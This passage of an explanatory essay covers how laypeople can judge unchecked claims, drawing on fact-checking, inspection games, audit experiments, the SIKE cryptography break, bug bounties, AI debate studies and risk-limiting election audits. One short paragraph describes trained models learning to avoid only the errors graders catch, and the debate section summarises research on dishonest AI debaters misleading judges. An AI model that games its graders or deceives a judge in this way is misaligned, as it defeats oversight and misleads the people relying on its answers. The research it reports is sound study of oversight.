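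The rule also gives each side something close to a veto. If one side's members have learned to reject every correction of their leader, notes correcting him won't appear. Cross-partisan checking therefore works worst on the claims that divide the parties most, which are the ones a layperson is most likely to want help with. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the election for which users had proposed accurate notes. X had not shown the note to all its users on 209 of them.

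About 26 per cent of the corrections to posts like these were published. If a reader thinks such a post is 50 per cent likely to be sound, seeing no note on it should raise that to at most 58 per cent, even if users had written a note for every misleading post. Professional fact-checkers also leave most false claims unchecked, but they can publish a verdict without the approval of people who dislike it.

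Cross-partisan checking thus strengthens the sixth premise for the verdicts it publishes but weakens the fourth and fifth for the rest, because readers never see some accurate reports. A platform could reduce this loss by keeping both systems, publishing a professional verdict at once, with the evidence and the fact-checker's name, and marking it later if people from both sides find it helpful. Readers who distrust fact-checkers could wait for the mark, though it might never appear on the most divisive questions.

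## When the threat of a check is enough

A voter who rejects every fact-check of his party's leader can still benefit from fact-checkers. If the leader expects them to expose a false figure, and thinks he would lose other voters as a result, he may leave the figure out of his speech. The voter then hears a more accurate speech. Similarly, the dam company may tell the town the truth because it fears an engineer will open the file, even if the engineer never does.

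With this kind of deterrence, the shopkeeper doesn't have to hear a verdict, tell a real one from a fake, or trust the person who gives it. But it works only if the company expects to lose more from a false claim, on average, than it would gain.

### When honesty pays

Imagine that the company knows its dam is unsafe. If it calls the dam safe and nobody finds out, it gains *g*, perhaps the price of the repairs it avoids. If someone exposes the claim, the company loses that gain and ends up worse off by *F* than if it had been honest, because of fines, lawsuits and lost business. As before, *c* is the chance that someone competent checks the claim and *d* is the chance that the check finds the error. If engineers report every fault they find, a false claim earns the company on average

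(1 − *cd*) × *g* − *cd* × *F*.

Honesty pays when this is less than zero, which means

*cd* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

If *g* is 10 and *F* is 90, the chance of exposure has to be above 10 per cent. Checks that find 30 per cent of errors, about the rate for medical reviewers, would then have to cover more than a third of all claims. If *F* is only 10, the chance of exposure has to be above 50 per cent, and even checking every claim would only raise it to 30 per cent.

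| Cost of exposure, when a false claim gains 10 | Chance of exposure needed | Claims to check if a check finds 30% of errors | Claims to check if a check finds 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | no rate is enough | 63% |
| 40 | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| 90 | 10% | 33% | 13% |
| 190 | 5% | 17% | 6% |

If checkers report only half of the faults they find, all the checking rates in the table double.

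Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty it has signed. He also considers false alarms, which make honesty less attractive because they can hurt an honest party. Suppose each check of a sound dam has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that costs the company 50. With *g* at 10, *F* at 90 and a 30 per cent chance of detection, engineers would have to check 40 per cent of claims instead of a third.

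The shopkeeper can be more confident in a claim nobody has checked if she knows the condition holds. Suppose 80 of every 100 dams are safe, and the owners of 12 of the 20 unsafe ones know about the fault. If all 100 owners say their dams are safe, she should be 80 per cent confident that any one of them is. If the threat of exposure stops the 12 from saying so, only 88 owners make the claim, and she should be 91 per cent confident (80 of 88). This holds even for a dam that no engineer has inspected, as long as its owner couldn't tell in advance that it would go unchecked.

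She can also check some parts of the condition without knowing any engineering, such as whether owners of failed dams have gone to prison and whether the regulator publishes how many files it inspects. But the company acts on its own estimate of the risk, so a regulator that inspects often without telling anyone may deter very little.

### When checker and company decide at the same time

The table treats the checking rate as fixed, but checkers also respond to how often companies lie. If almost nobody lies, a checker who is looking for lies has little reason to check. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, which began with studies of arms control in the 1960s.

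In the simplest version, the checker and the company decide at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. A check costs the checker *k*, and exposing a false claim is worth *v* to him. If a share *x* of claims is false, a check brings him *x* × *d* × *v* on average. When this is more than *k*, he checks more often and companies lie less. When it is less than *k*, he checks less often and they lie more. The only point at which neither side gains by changing is

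*x* = *k*/(*dv*) and *c* = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)).

The share of false claims depends on the checker's costs and rewards, not on the company's penalty. For example, if a check costs 3, exposing a false claim is worth 50 to the checker, and a check detects a false claim 30 per cent of the time, then 20 per cent of claims are false. When the company's gain from lying, *g*, is 10 and its penalty, *F*, is 90, the checker examines a third of claims. If the government raises *F* to 190, the checker examines only a sixth, and 20 per cent are still false. The harsher penalty makes lying less attractive, so checkers find fewer lies per check and cut back until lying is as attractive as before.

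Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, try to show that penalties matter after all. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy others who did better than they did. In an infinite population, crime and inspection rates circle endlessly around the values above. In a finite population, chance eventually pushes the rates to an extreme at which everyone behaves alike, and this extreme is more likely to be one without crime when penalties are high or low than when they are intermediate. When inspectors are very rare, though, the penalty again makes no difference. The result also depends on people only copying one another, so that once nobody commits a crime, nobody can start again, whereas a real company could decide to lie without copying anyone.

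A simpler solution is to give the checker a share of the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, the transport association keeps the fines. It inspects a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who ride without a ticket equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and inspections costing 1.50 euros each, inspectors would check 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent would ride without a ticket. Doubling the fine would halve both figures. The short sellers who questioned Wirecard's accounts had a similar incentive to check.

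### Announcing the rate in advance

The checker prevents more lies if he can commit to a checking rate before companies decide. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. In the example with *F* at 90, a regulator could announce that it will check 34 per cent of files, chosen at random. A false claim would then cost a company 0.2 on average, so no company that believed the announcement and cared only about money would make one. The regulator would check almost exactly as many files as before, but false claims would fall from 20 per cent to nearly none.

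This also works when the checker can make only a few inspections. In *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel 2016), the inspector spreads a limited number of visits at random over a longer period. If he commits to the schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. An earlier version (2014) gives the best timing for a single visit. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from one successful violation, an inspector with one visit in four years should give each of the first three years a 20 per cent chance and the last year a 40 per cent chance. An early visit removes the threat of inspection for the remaining years, so a regulator with one inspector has some reason to let dam owners think that the inspector might come back.

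The promise to check is hard to keep. Once companies are honest, the regulator's checks find nothing, and it could save money by quietly checking less. Bitcoin miners who skip their checks give in to a similar temptation. A checker who is paid only for the lies he exposes would have no reason to make the promise, because he would earn nothing if it kept everyone honest. A law that fixes the rate of checking and a public lottery that picks which files to check would make it harder for the regulator to back out.

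Checks that deter lies can also look like a waste of money. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus pointed out that a single inspector would easily pay for himself, because so many passengers would travel without a ticket, while inspectors who checked everybody would collect no fines, because everybody would buy a ticket. The treasurer may still have been right, since Avenhaus thought regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

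### Roads, taxes and town budgets

The theory assumes that people respond to the chance of a check before it happens. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with money from a national programme, usually about 8,800 dollars each. The government ordinarily audited about 4 per cent of such projects. In randomly selected subdistricts containing 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction started that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

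To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost in building, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. If the audits had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the gap was 9.1 percentage points, which chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time. The result for the road alone is less secure, because when he compared only villages in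 similar groups, the gap shrank to 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The threat seems to have mattered more than the audits themselves. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only afterwards, once the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. Even in the villages visited only afterwards, officials had spent more of the money on the road before any auditor arrived than they would have without the threat.

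Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing, which is what the condition predicts if checks often fail to prove theft or the penalty is small. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but it was mostly missing paperwork, such as a purchase with no receipt, and courts rarely punished village officials. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and only about 6 per cent was missing in those villages. Officials facing an audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check, so the threat may have moved some of the corruption into hiring.

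Olken also sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, to raise the chance that villagers would expose theft. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. The invitations reduced missing wages, but total missing spending did not measurably fall. He suggests that villagers had a strong reason to watch their own pay but left it to others to check materials such as gravel.

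*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The researchers had half of them, chosen at random, thoroughly audited and left the others alone. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups. They report that both a past audit and a letter raised self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. The letters therefore raised the income people declared before anyone had checked their returns.

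The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* also puts the evasion rate at 0.3 per cent on income that an employer, bank or other third party reported to the tax office, and 37 per cent on income that only the taxpayer reported. Types of income were not assigned at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the letters. But it fits the condition well, because a computer can easily compare two reports of the same salary, which brings both *c* and *d* close to one. NBER's research summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes low tax evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

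Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 were repeat visits. Because the lottery was random, later audits can show the effect of earlier ones. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found 8 per cent less corruption in places with a past audit, and a 20 per cent higher likelihood of later legal action.

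The 8 per cent fall is much smaller than the one Olken found, which was about 30 per cent of the original level. But every Brazilian municipality in the lottery already faced the threat of an audit, so the 8 per cent measures only what a past audit adds to that threat. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' behaviour to estimate that most of the fall came from fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution, whereas the officials Olken studied seem to have feared voters more than courts.

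### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence can't stop a company from making a claim that it believes. In the example of 100 dams, eight owners didn't know that their dams were unsafe, and no penalty for lying would have stopped them from claiming the dams were safe. The shopkeeper's confidence therefore stays at 91 per cent however large *F* becomes. Honest mistakes matter to a layperson, who wants to know whether a claim is correct, because a mistake about seepage is as dangerous as a lie. They may matter little in deciding how often inspectors should check. Avenhaus notes that passengers who forget their monthly tickets hardly change the results of his model.

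The threat of a check can still make people more careful. A company that expects engineers to look for errors may pay for a second opinion before it publishes. But if courts punish only deliberate lies, the company may prefer not to survey the rock, because it can't lie about a fault it doesn't know about. To encourage companies to look for faults, the penalty has to cover carelessness too.

The threat also works only if there is someone to punish. Suppose there is an even chance that the manager who approved the claim will have left with his bonus before anyone exposes it. With *g* at 10, *F* at 90 and detection at 30 per cent, engineers would have to check two thirds of claims instead of one third to keep him honest. If the company owns nothing but the dam, it may go bankrupt before it pays the town much compensation, which limits its *F* however large a penalty the law sets. An anonymous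 paper mill may lose only a rejected manuscript.

Exposure may also do little harm to the person exposed because the people whose opinion matters to him don't care. The dam manager who has warned his supporters that engineers will criticize him out of greed loses few of them when the criticism comes. The party leader drops his false figure only while he needs voters who would believe the correction. Once he depends only on loyal supporters, fact-checkers give him no reason to be accurate.

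### Claims made by a machine

An AI system can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so any penalty for its false claims has to fall on someone else, usually its developer. A chatbot's false answer is normally an honest mistake on the developer's part, since nobody at the company decided to mislead that reader. Threatening the developer therefore can't prevent a particular error, but it can make the company spend more on reducing errors in general.

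How much a developer gains by reducing false answers depends on how often readers catch them and how much each one caught costs the developer. Suppose a developer could cut the share of false answers from 5 to 2 per cent, preventing 30,000 in a million. If readers check 1 per cent of answers, roughly how often people in the Pew study clicked a link in Google's AI summaries, and find 30 per cent of the errors when they do, they would catch only 90 of those 30,000. If each one caught costs the developer 10 dollars in refunds and lost business, the improvement is worth 900 dollars to it. If each costs 10,000 dollars in compensation, the improvement is worth 900,000 dollars. The first draft of California's SB 813 would have lowered this value for certified developers by giving them a defence in court, so the certifier's checks would have had to make up the difference.

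An outside body could give the developer a stronger incentive by testing the error rate instead of waiting for complaints. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, it would find about 50 errors at the higher rate and 20 at the lower one if it caught them all, and chance would rarely make one rate look like the other. The body could announce that it will draw such a sample every month and publish the result. It would check only a tiny share of answers, but the developer could be nearly certain that a high error rate would become public. A reader would have some reason to trust an answer nobody had checked, though only to the extent that her question resembled those in the sample.

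Developers also use something like a penalty when they train a model to avoid answers that graders mark as false. The model may then learn to avoid the errors that graders catch and keep making the others, much as the Indonesian officials hired relatives because the auditors weren't checking for that. If graders miss most subtle errors, the mistakes that remain after training could be harder for a layperson to notice.

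A developer has most to fear from a check when a claim draws a lot of attention. OpenAI could be sure that specialists would examine its Navier–Stokes proof and that newspapers would report a failure. Neither is likely when a chatbot tells one resident that her dam is safe. But an engineer who signs a calculation that an AI wrote may lose her licence if it is wrong, which gives her a reason to check it that the developer may not have. The shopkeeper can ask who signed the calculation and what that person would lose if it were wrong.

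## What surviving open challenge shows

Besides having an engineer sign its calculation, the dam company could offer a large reward to anyone who finds a fault. If nobody has claimed the money after ten years, the shopkeeper may feel she has more evidence than the company's word or one signature.

### Mill and Popper

The best-known version of this argument is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that because people make mistakes, they can rely on a belief only if others have been free to attack it. Mill wrote that the beliefs we have most reason to hold rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought people could not be as sure even of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it.

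Mill also considered people who can't follow the argument. Some of his opponents thought ordinary people needn't hear objections, because they could trust trained specialists to have answered them all. Mill replied that even these people need some assurance that the answers are good, and that they can't have it unless objectors are free to speak and to say that an answer has failed.

The philosopher Karl Popper made attempted refutation central to science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific theories entail predictions that future observations might show to be false. He thought we should ask what tests a hypothesis has withstood rather than how probable it is. He called a theory that had passed severe tests "corroborated", and meant this only as a description of its past. The shopkeeper needs more than that, because she has to decide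 whether to go on living below the dam, and that depends on how likely it is to hold. The model below therefore turns survival into a probability, which Popper advised against.

### A model of survival

Suppose a claim is flawed and *N* challengers examine it independently. If each would find the flaw with probability *h*, they all miss it with probability

(1 − *h*)^*N*.

With *h* at 2 per cent, a flawed claim survives ten challengers about 82 per cent of the time and 200 challengers about 2 per cent of the time. If sound claims always survive, the shopkeeper can divide her odds that the claim is sound by a flawed claim's chance of surviving, as with silence.

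The challengers may also share a blind spot. If one flawed claim in ten has a flaw that all of them would miss, the survival rate for flawed claims is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*N*, which can't fall below 10 per cent. The last two columns of the table are for someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim.

| Challengers | Flawed claims that survive, no blind spot | Flawed claims that survive, with blind spot | Probability the claim is sound, no blind spot | Probability the claim is sound, with blind spot |
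|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 84% | 55% | 54% |
| 50 | 36% | 43% | 73% | 70% |
| 200 | 2% | 12% | 98% | 90% |
| 1,000 | close to 0 | 10% | close to 100% | 91% |

She learns very little from ten challengers in either case. With a blind spot, increasing the number of challengers from 200 to 1,000 adds about one percentage point.

### SIKE

Cryptographers openly rely on this kind of argument. Nobody can prove that a practical encryption scheme is unbreakable, so they come to trust one after enough people have tried for long enough to break it and failed (*‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, Quanta Magazine, 2022). In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for encryption that could resist quantum computers, which may one day break current methods. It published the entries and asked everyone to attack them.

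One entry, SIKE, used a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. It relies on an enormous network whose points are elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of today's encryption also uses. Two people, Alice and Bob, start at the same point. Each takes a secret random walk and publishes its endpoint. Each then repeats the same walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same point, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper knows the published endpoints but not the routes. For the second walks to meet, Alice and Bob must also publish some extra information about their first ones.

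On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the contest's fourth round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven, published an attack that recovered the secret key. Decru had been trying to extend the scheme. While reading around the subject, the two found a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about surfaces made from pairs of curves, and Castryck said that working out the attack then took them a day or two. With the extra information, the theorem let them guess the secret walk one small piece at a time, testing each guess before going on to the next. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) reported that a single processor core broke the weakest version in about 62 minutes and the strongest in under 21 hours.

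Kani's theorem had been in print for longer than the scheme had existed. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on such surfaces, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of using them in an attack. This looks like the blind spot in the model. SIKE's challengers were skilled and had years to work, but most of them looked at the problem in the same way. Once somebody tried a different approach, *h* rose almost at once. Just before publishing, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas.

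### What outsiders could have known before the break

Earlier attacks gave little warning that SIKE would be broken. The cryptographer Chris Peikert, quoted by StatNano (2022), said that serious attacks usually come soon after a proposal or after a series of smaller advances, whereas SIKE went from "essentially no progress" in over a decade to "a total break". There had been some partial results, and Castryck and Decru (2023) lists an attack on versions in which Alice's and Bob's walks differ greatly in length. But a layperson could hardly have judged what that meant for SIKE itself.

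She could have read how NIST ranked the scheme. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that the third round had separated finalists, which NIST thought could become standards soon, from alternates, which would probably need another round. SIKE was an alternate. In its *Third Round Status Report*, published weeks before the break, NIST recommended other schemes and kept SIKE for further study. This was a useful caution, but finalists could be broken too. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens of IBM found an attack that could break it in a weekend.

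An outsider could also have counted how often schemes like SIKE fail. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, tracked all 69 complete entries to the contest. Researchers broke 20 of them in the first round, which lasted about a year. By Bernstein's count, about a quarter of the entries that survived that round had been broken by November 2023, as had 36 per cent of those NIST chose for the second round.

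These figures include SIKE and were not available in July 2022, but the breaks up to then were public. In the earlier contest that chose AES, attackers had also broken about a third of the 15 entries within twelve months. Someone who knew this might have given SIKE perhaps a 75% chance of lasting a few more years. Bernstein counts an entry as broken if its smallest version is known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, and many of these breaks were far less complete than SIKE's. He also judged the original 2017 designs and ignored later repairs.

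NIST's choices did worse than the unbroken entries as a whole, possibly because researchers concentrated their attacks on the schemes NIST had picked, since those were more likely to be used. If so, some of the other schemes have survived only because few people tried to break them.

Bernstein also warned against judging a selection on the day it is made. Any process that excludes schemes already known to be broken has a perfect record at first, even if some of the schemes it selects can be broken. A layperson who hears that nobody has broken an approved scheme therefore needs to know how long ago it was approved.

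He criticised a model similar to the one above, in which every scheme can be broken and the chance of a break approaches certainty as researchers spend more time on it. Because the model gives each scheme its own rate, no result could count against it. A break confirms it, and the lack of one is taken to mean only that researchers need more time. The survival model has the same problem if she picks *h* for a single claim after seeing what happened, so she has to estimate *h* from a group of similar claims, as Bernstein did with the 69 entries.

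Because of this uncertainty, NIST chose a second scheme, HQC, in March 2025 to stand beside its main standard. The two rest on different mathematical problems, so one discovery is unlikely to defeat both. NIST has also been cautious in a newer contest for digital signatures. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* reports that NIST dropped five schemes after 18 months of public attack, which ended in May 2026. A post in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* quotes NIST as saying it is unlikely to approve any scheme from Rainbow's family without a further round.

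### Bug bounties and the value of an unclaimed reward

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. An unclaimed bounty is evidence of sound software only if skilled people could examine the software and wanted to.

The size of the reward matters because someone who finds a flaw may be able to sell it elsewhere. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty to two million dollars, for the kind of attack that spyware firms use against individual people. Brokers who supply governments have offered similar sums. If the bounty is 500 dollars, people may have found serious flaws and sold them to someone else. An intelligence agency that broke an encryption standard would probably also keep quiet and read the messages, so surviving a public contest is evidence only about challengers who would publish.

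A large number of challengers can be misleading too. If 10,000 people sign up and each has one chance in 10,000 of finding a flaw, a flawed product survives 37 per cent of the time. With the 200 better challengers in the table, it survives 2 per cent of the time. Weak challengers can also get in the way of strong ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, announced in January 2026 that its bounty would end. The bounty had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. But his small team had to read every report, and by 2025 fewer than one in twenty was genuine. AI systems had written many of the rest.

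Outsiders seldom hear about people who looked for a flaw and found nothing. *How to not break SIDH* (Martindale and Panny, 2019) is an exception. It describes several natural ways to attack SIKE, including some that use the extra information Alice and Bob publish, and explains why each seems to fail. Such a list shows that competent people tried and which methods they used, but it couldn't include methods nobody had thought of. Three years later, Martindale was one of the people working towards a successful attack.

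The terms of a challenge can make it impossible to win. In 2011 Stefan Lanka, a German biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, offered 100,000 euros for a scientific paper that proved that it does and gave its size. The doctor David Bardens sent him six. A court ordered Lanka to pay in 2015, but an appeal court reversed this the next year because Lanka had asked for a single paper and was entitled to set his own terms. If the dam company writes the rules and judges the entries, its unclaimed reward may be equally weak evidence for its claims.

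### Whether laypeople can tell who won

Mill's argument assumes that people will notice when a challenge succeeds. When laypeople watch two specialists argue, they see mostly rhetoric, which is why Grundmann and Levy gave debate little weight.

This problem did not arise with SIKE. Microsoft had offered 50,000 dollars to anyone who broke a small version, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, planned to solve that challenge in front of an audience in under five minutes. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes rewriting the attack in free software so that others could run it, and says that nothing is more convincing than watching the secret key appear. SIKE's own team then accepted that the scheme was insecure and advised people not to use it. A layperson who knew no mathematics could understand that admission, which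 the team had strong reasons not to make.

Survival is much weaker evidence when a challenge succeeds only by offering a better argument. Suppose that, in the example of the 200 challengers with a blind spot, the shopkeeper recognises a successful objection only half the time. A flawed claim now seems to her to survive 56 per cent of the time instead of 12, and her confidence rises from 50 to 64 per cent instead of 90. If she also mistakes a bad objection for a good one in 30 per cent of sound claims, her confidence rises only to 56 per cent.

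AI researchers have studied this problem because people may soon have to judge answers from systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent with no help and 78 per cent after hearing from one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges were right 48 per cent of the time with no help and 76 per cent after a debate. A program marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, so the judges didn't have to rely on rhetoric alone.

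Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the whole problem and lacked only skill, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The shopkeeper's case is closer to the second kind, because she has the company's file but can't judge it.

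Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked human judges with mainstream or sceptical views to assess disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue did better than those who talked to one, by up to about 10 per cent. On Covid claims, the gain was about 15 per cent for judges with mainstream views but only about 5 per cent for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

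A 2025 study by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna is less encouraging. It had one copy of an AI model give a true answer, a second argue hard for a false one, and a third act as judge. The judge often chose the false answer, often with high confidence. This was a poor debate because the truthful side had only one turn and couldn't reply, but many public disputes reach laypeople in the same form.

A debate can fail if the dishonest side makes its argument too long to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which the dishonest debater builds a case from many plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, so the judge sees no refutation. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which, under certain mathematical assumptions, the honest side can win without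 doing vastly more work than its opponent. Their proof is about idealised debaters and doesn't show that human judges would follow such a debate.

In the debates that helped most, the judge could rely on something besides the speakers, such as a quotation that a program had confirmed. The dam company could design its challenge the same way. It could hand the reward to a body the residents also trust, let that body choose the judges, and publish every entry with its answer. It could also agree to pay the reward if the pressure gauges under the dam read higher than its file predicts, since the shopkeeper could see those readings for herself.

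## Election checks that citizens can take part in

People watching a count of paper votes need much less expert help than residents who can read a dam's pressure gauge but depend on engineers for nearly everything else about the dam. Anyone who can recognise a cross and add up can stand near the table and notice if a ballot is put on the wrong pile. People lose this ability when a computer counts the votes, and in 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not take it away.

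### The German ruling on voting machines

In the 2005 election to the German parliament, the Bundestag, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys and saw their choices on a display. The machines stored the votes only electronically and showed or printed the totals at the end of the day. The interior ministry had approved the machines after a technical institute tested samples, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing company secrets. Two voters challenged the election.

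In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the judges held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". They argued that a parliament gets its authority from the vote, so voters need to be able to see for themselves that the vote was sound, and officials' duty to run it properly isn't enough. They also argued that outsiders can hardly detect a fault in software, and that one fault can affect every machine that runs it. They thought that falsifying a paper election, by contrast, takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

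The government's side could point to a good deal of expert checking, but the judges said that official tests, seals, secure storage and even publication of the source code could not make up for what citizens couldn't see. Only specialists can evaluate a test or a program, the judges said, and they do it long before polling day, so the program they examined may not be the one that runs in the polling station. But the judges' main objection would apply even if it were, because a citizen could have good evidence that a well-tested machine counts correctly and still be unable to verify for herself the election that puts the government in power.

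The judges considered three arguments for the machines:

- Machines prevent accidental spoiled ballots and counting mistakes. The judges replied that a machine can do this and also leave a record that people can check.
- Public checking might endanger the secret ballot. They saw no conflict, since a voter can inspect a record of her own vote in private.
- Machines give faster results. They found no constitutional need for speed, and noted that Germany usually had a preliminary result within hours anyway.

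The court did make one large exception for postal voting, which it allows because it helps more people take part, even though nobody can watch a postal voter fill in her ballot at home. In 2021 nearly half of German voters voted by post, so the exception now covers much of the election. No citizen can watch every polling station either, so each relies on strangers for most of the count. But those strangers need no training, and any citizen could take their place.

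The court did not ban voting machines. It said a machine could print a paper record for the voter to check, or scan a ballot she had marked. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested the machines had miscounted.

### Checking a machine count with dice

With paper ballots, people can check a computer's count without recounting every vote. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine a random sample of ballots and continue to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support the announced outcome. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the announced outcome is wrong. With a limit of 5 per cent, an audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

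Right outcomes always pass the audit in the end, and wrong ones pass at most 5 per cent of the time, so passing multiplies the odds that the outcome is right by at least twenty. The chance that the final result is wrong is usually much lower than 5 per cent, because most announced results are right to begin with.

The most efficient kind of audit has four steps:

1. Officials publish a list of how many ballots are in each box, and the machine's reading of every ballot.
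2. People in the room roll dice to produce a number called the seed. A public program turns the seed into a long list of random ballot numbers.
3. Auditors fetch those ballots and compare each one by eye with the machine's reading.
4. They stop if the ballots match well enough. Otherwise they draw more, and if necessary count them all.

Officials have to publish the readings before anyone rolls the dice. Otherwise, a cheat could wait for the roll and correct only the few readings that the auditors were about to examine. Several people should contribute to the seed, because one honest contributor is enough to stop the others from rigging it. Anyone can then run the program on their own computer and confirm that it gives the same list.

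*Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2010) gives a method for deciding how many ballots to draw at random for an audit. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the machine reports that the winner led by 2,000 votes, a margin of 2 per cent. If he actually lost or tied, the machine's errors must have added at least 2,000 votes to his lead. One misread ballot can add at most two, when the machine reads a vote for his opponent as a vote for him. So the machine must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or one in a hundred. The chance that *n* random ballots include none of these is at most 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 ballots.

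Stark's method requires slightly more. With *m* for the margin and α for the risk limit, the number is

*n* = 2γ × ln(1/α) / *m* = 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.02 ≈ 311.

The factor γ is set slightly above one because, at exactly one, a single vote that the machine had given to the wrong candidate would force a full count. If all 311 ballots match the machine's readings, the auditors can stop. If the machine read one blank ballot as a vote for the winner, they need to check about 70 more ballots, and if it switched one vote from the loser to the winner, they need to check about 350 more.

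The formula doesn't include the size of the electorate, so 311 ballots are enough for a town or a whole country with the same margin. Auditors would need more ballots for a narrower margin, about 1,245 at half a per cent.

Some voting systems can't report how they read each ballot. For these, auditors can draw a sample of ballots and check whether it favours the announced winner, but this takes much longer. The table uses Lindeman and Stark's figures for a 10 per cent risk limit, and assumes two candidates, no blank ballots and no misreadings.

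| Winner's share | Ballots needed if auditors compare each with the machine's reading | Ballots needed on average if they look only at the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 120 |
| 55% | 48 | 480 |
| 52% | 120 | 3,860 |

In 2011, the voting system in Merced County, California, couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a graduate student wrote a program that read images of all 7,120 ballots. It found the same winners as the county's system. Officials posted the program's readings online, and the four people present each supplied two digits of the seed used to select ballots at random. Auditors then drew 198 ballots, and all of them matched the posted readings.

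The number of ballot cards auditors must check can depend heavily on their method. Stark (2023) reports that auditors in Georgia tabulated more than 231,000 cards in 2022, and that a newer method of his would have needed about 1,300.

### What an observer still has to trust

An observer with no training can watch the dice being rolled, follow an auditor to the right box and see which name is marked on the ballot. She can compare the ballot with the reading that officials published, and use a pocket calculator to check whether the auditors may stop.

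A citizen who takes part may not be able to tell whether the stopping rule is correct. The argument about one ballot in a hundred needs only school mathematics, but the allowance for mismatches is harder. Her trust in the rule is still about as well founded as trust in expert checking can be, because the same formula applies to every election, it has been public since 2010, and any losing party could hire a statistician to challenge it.

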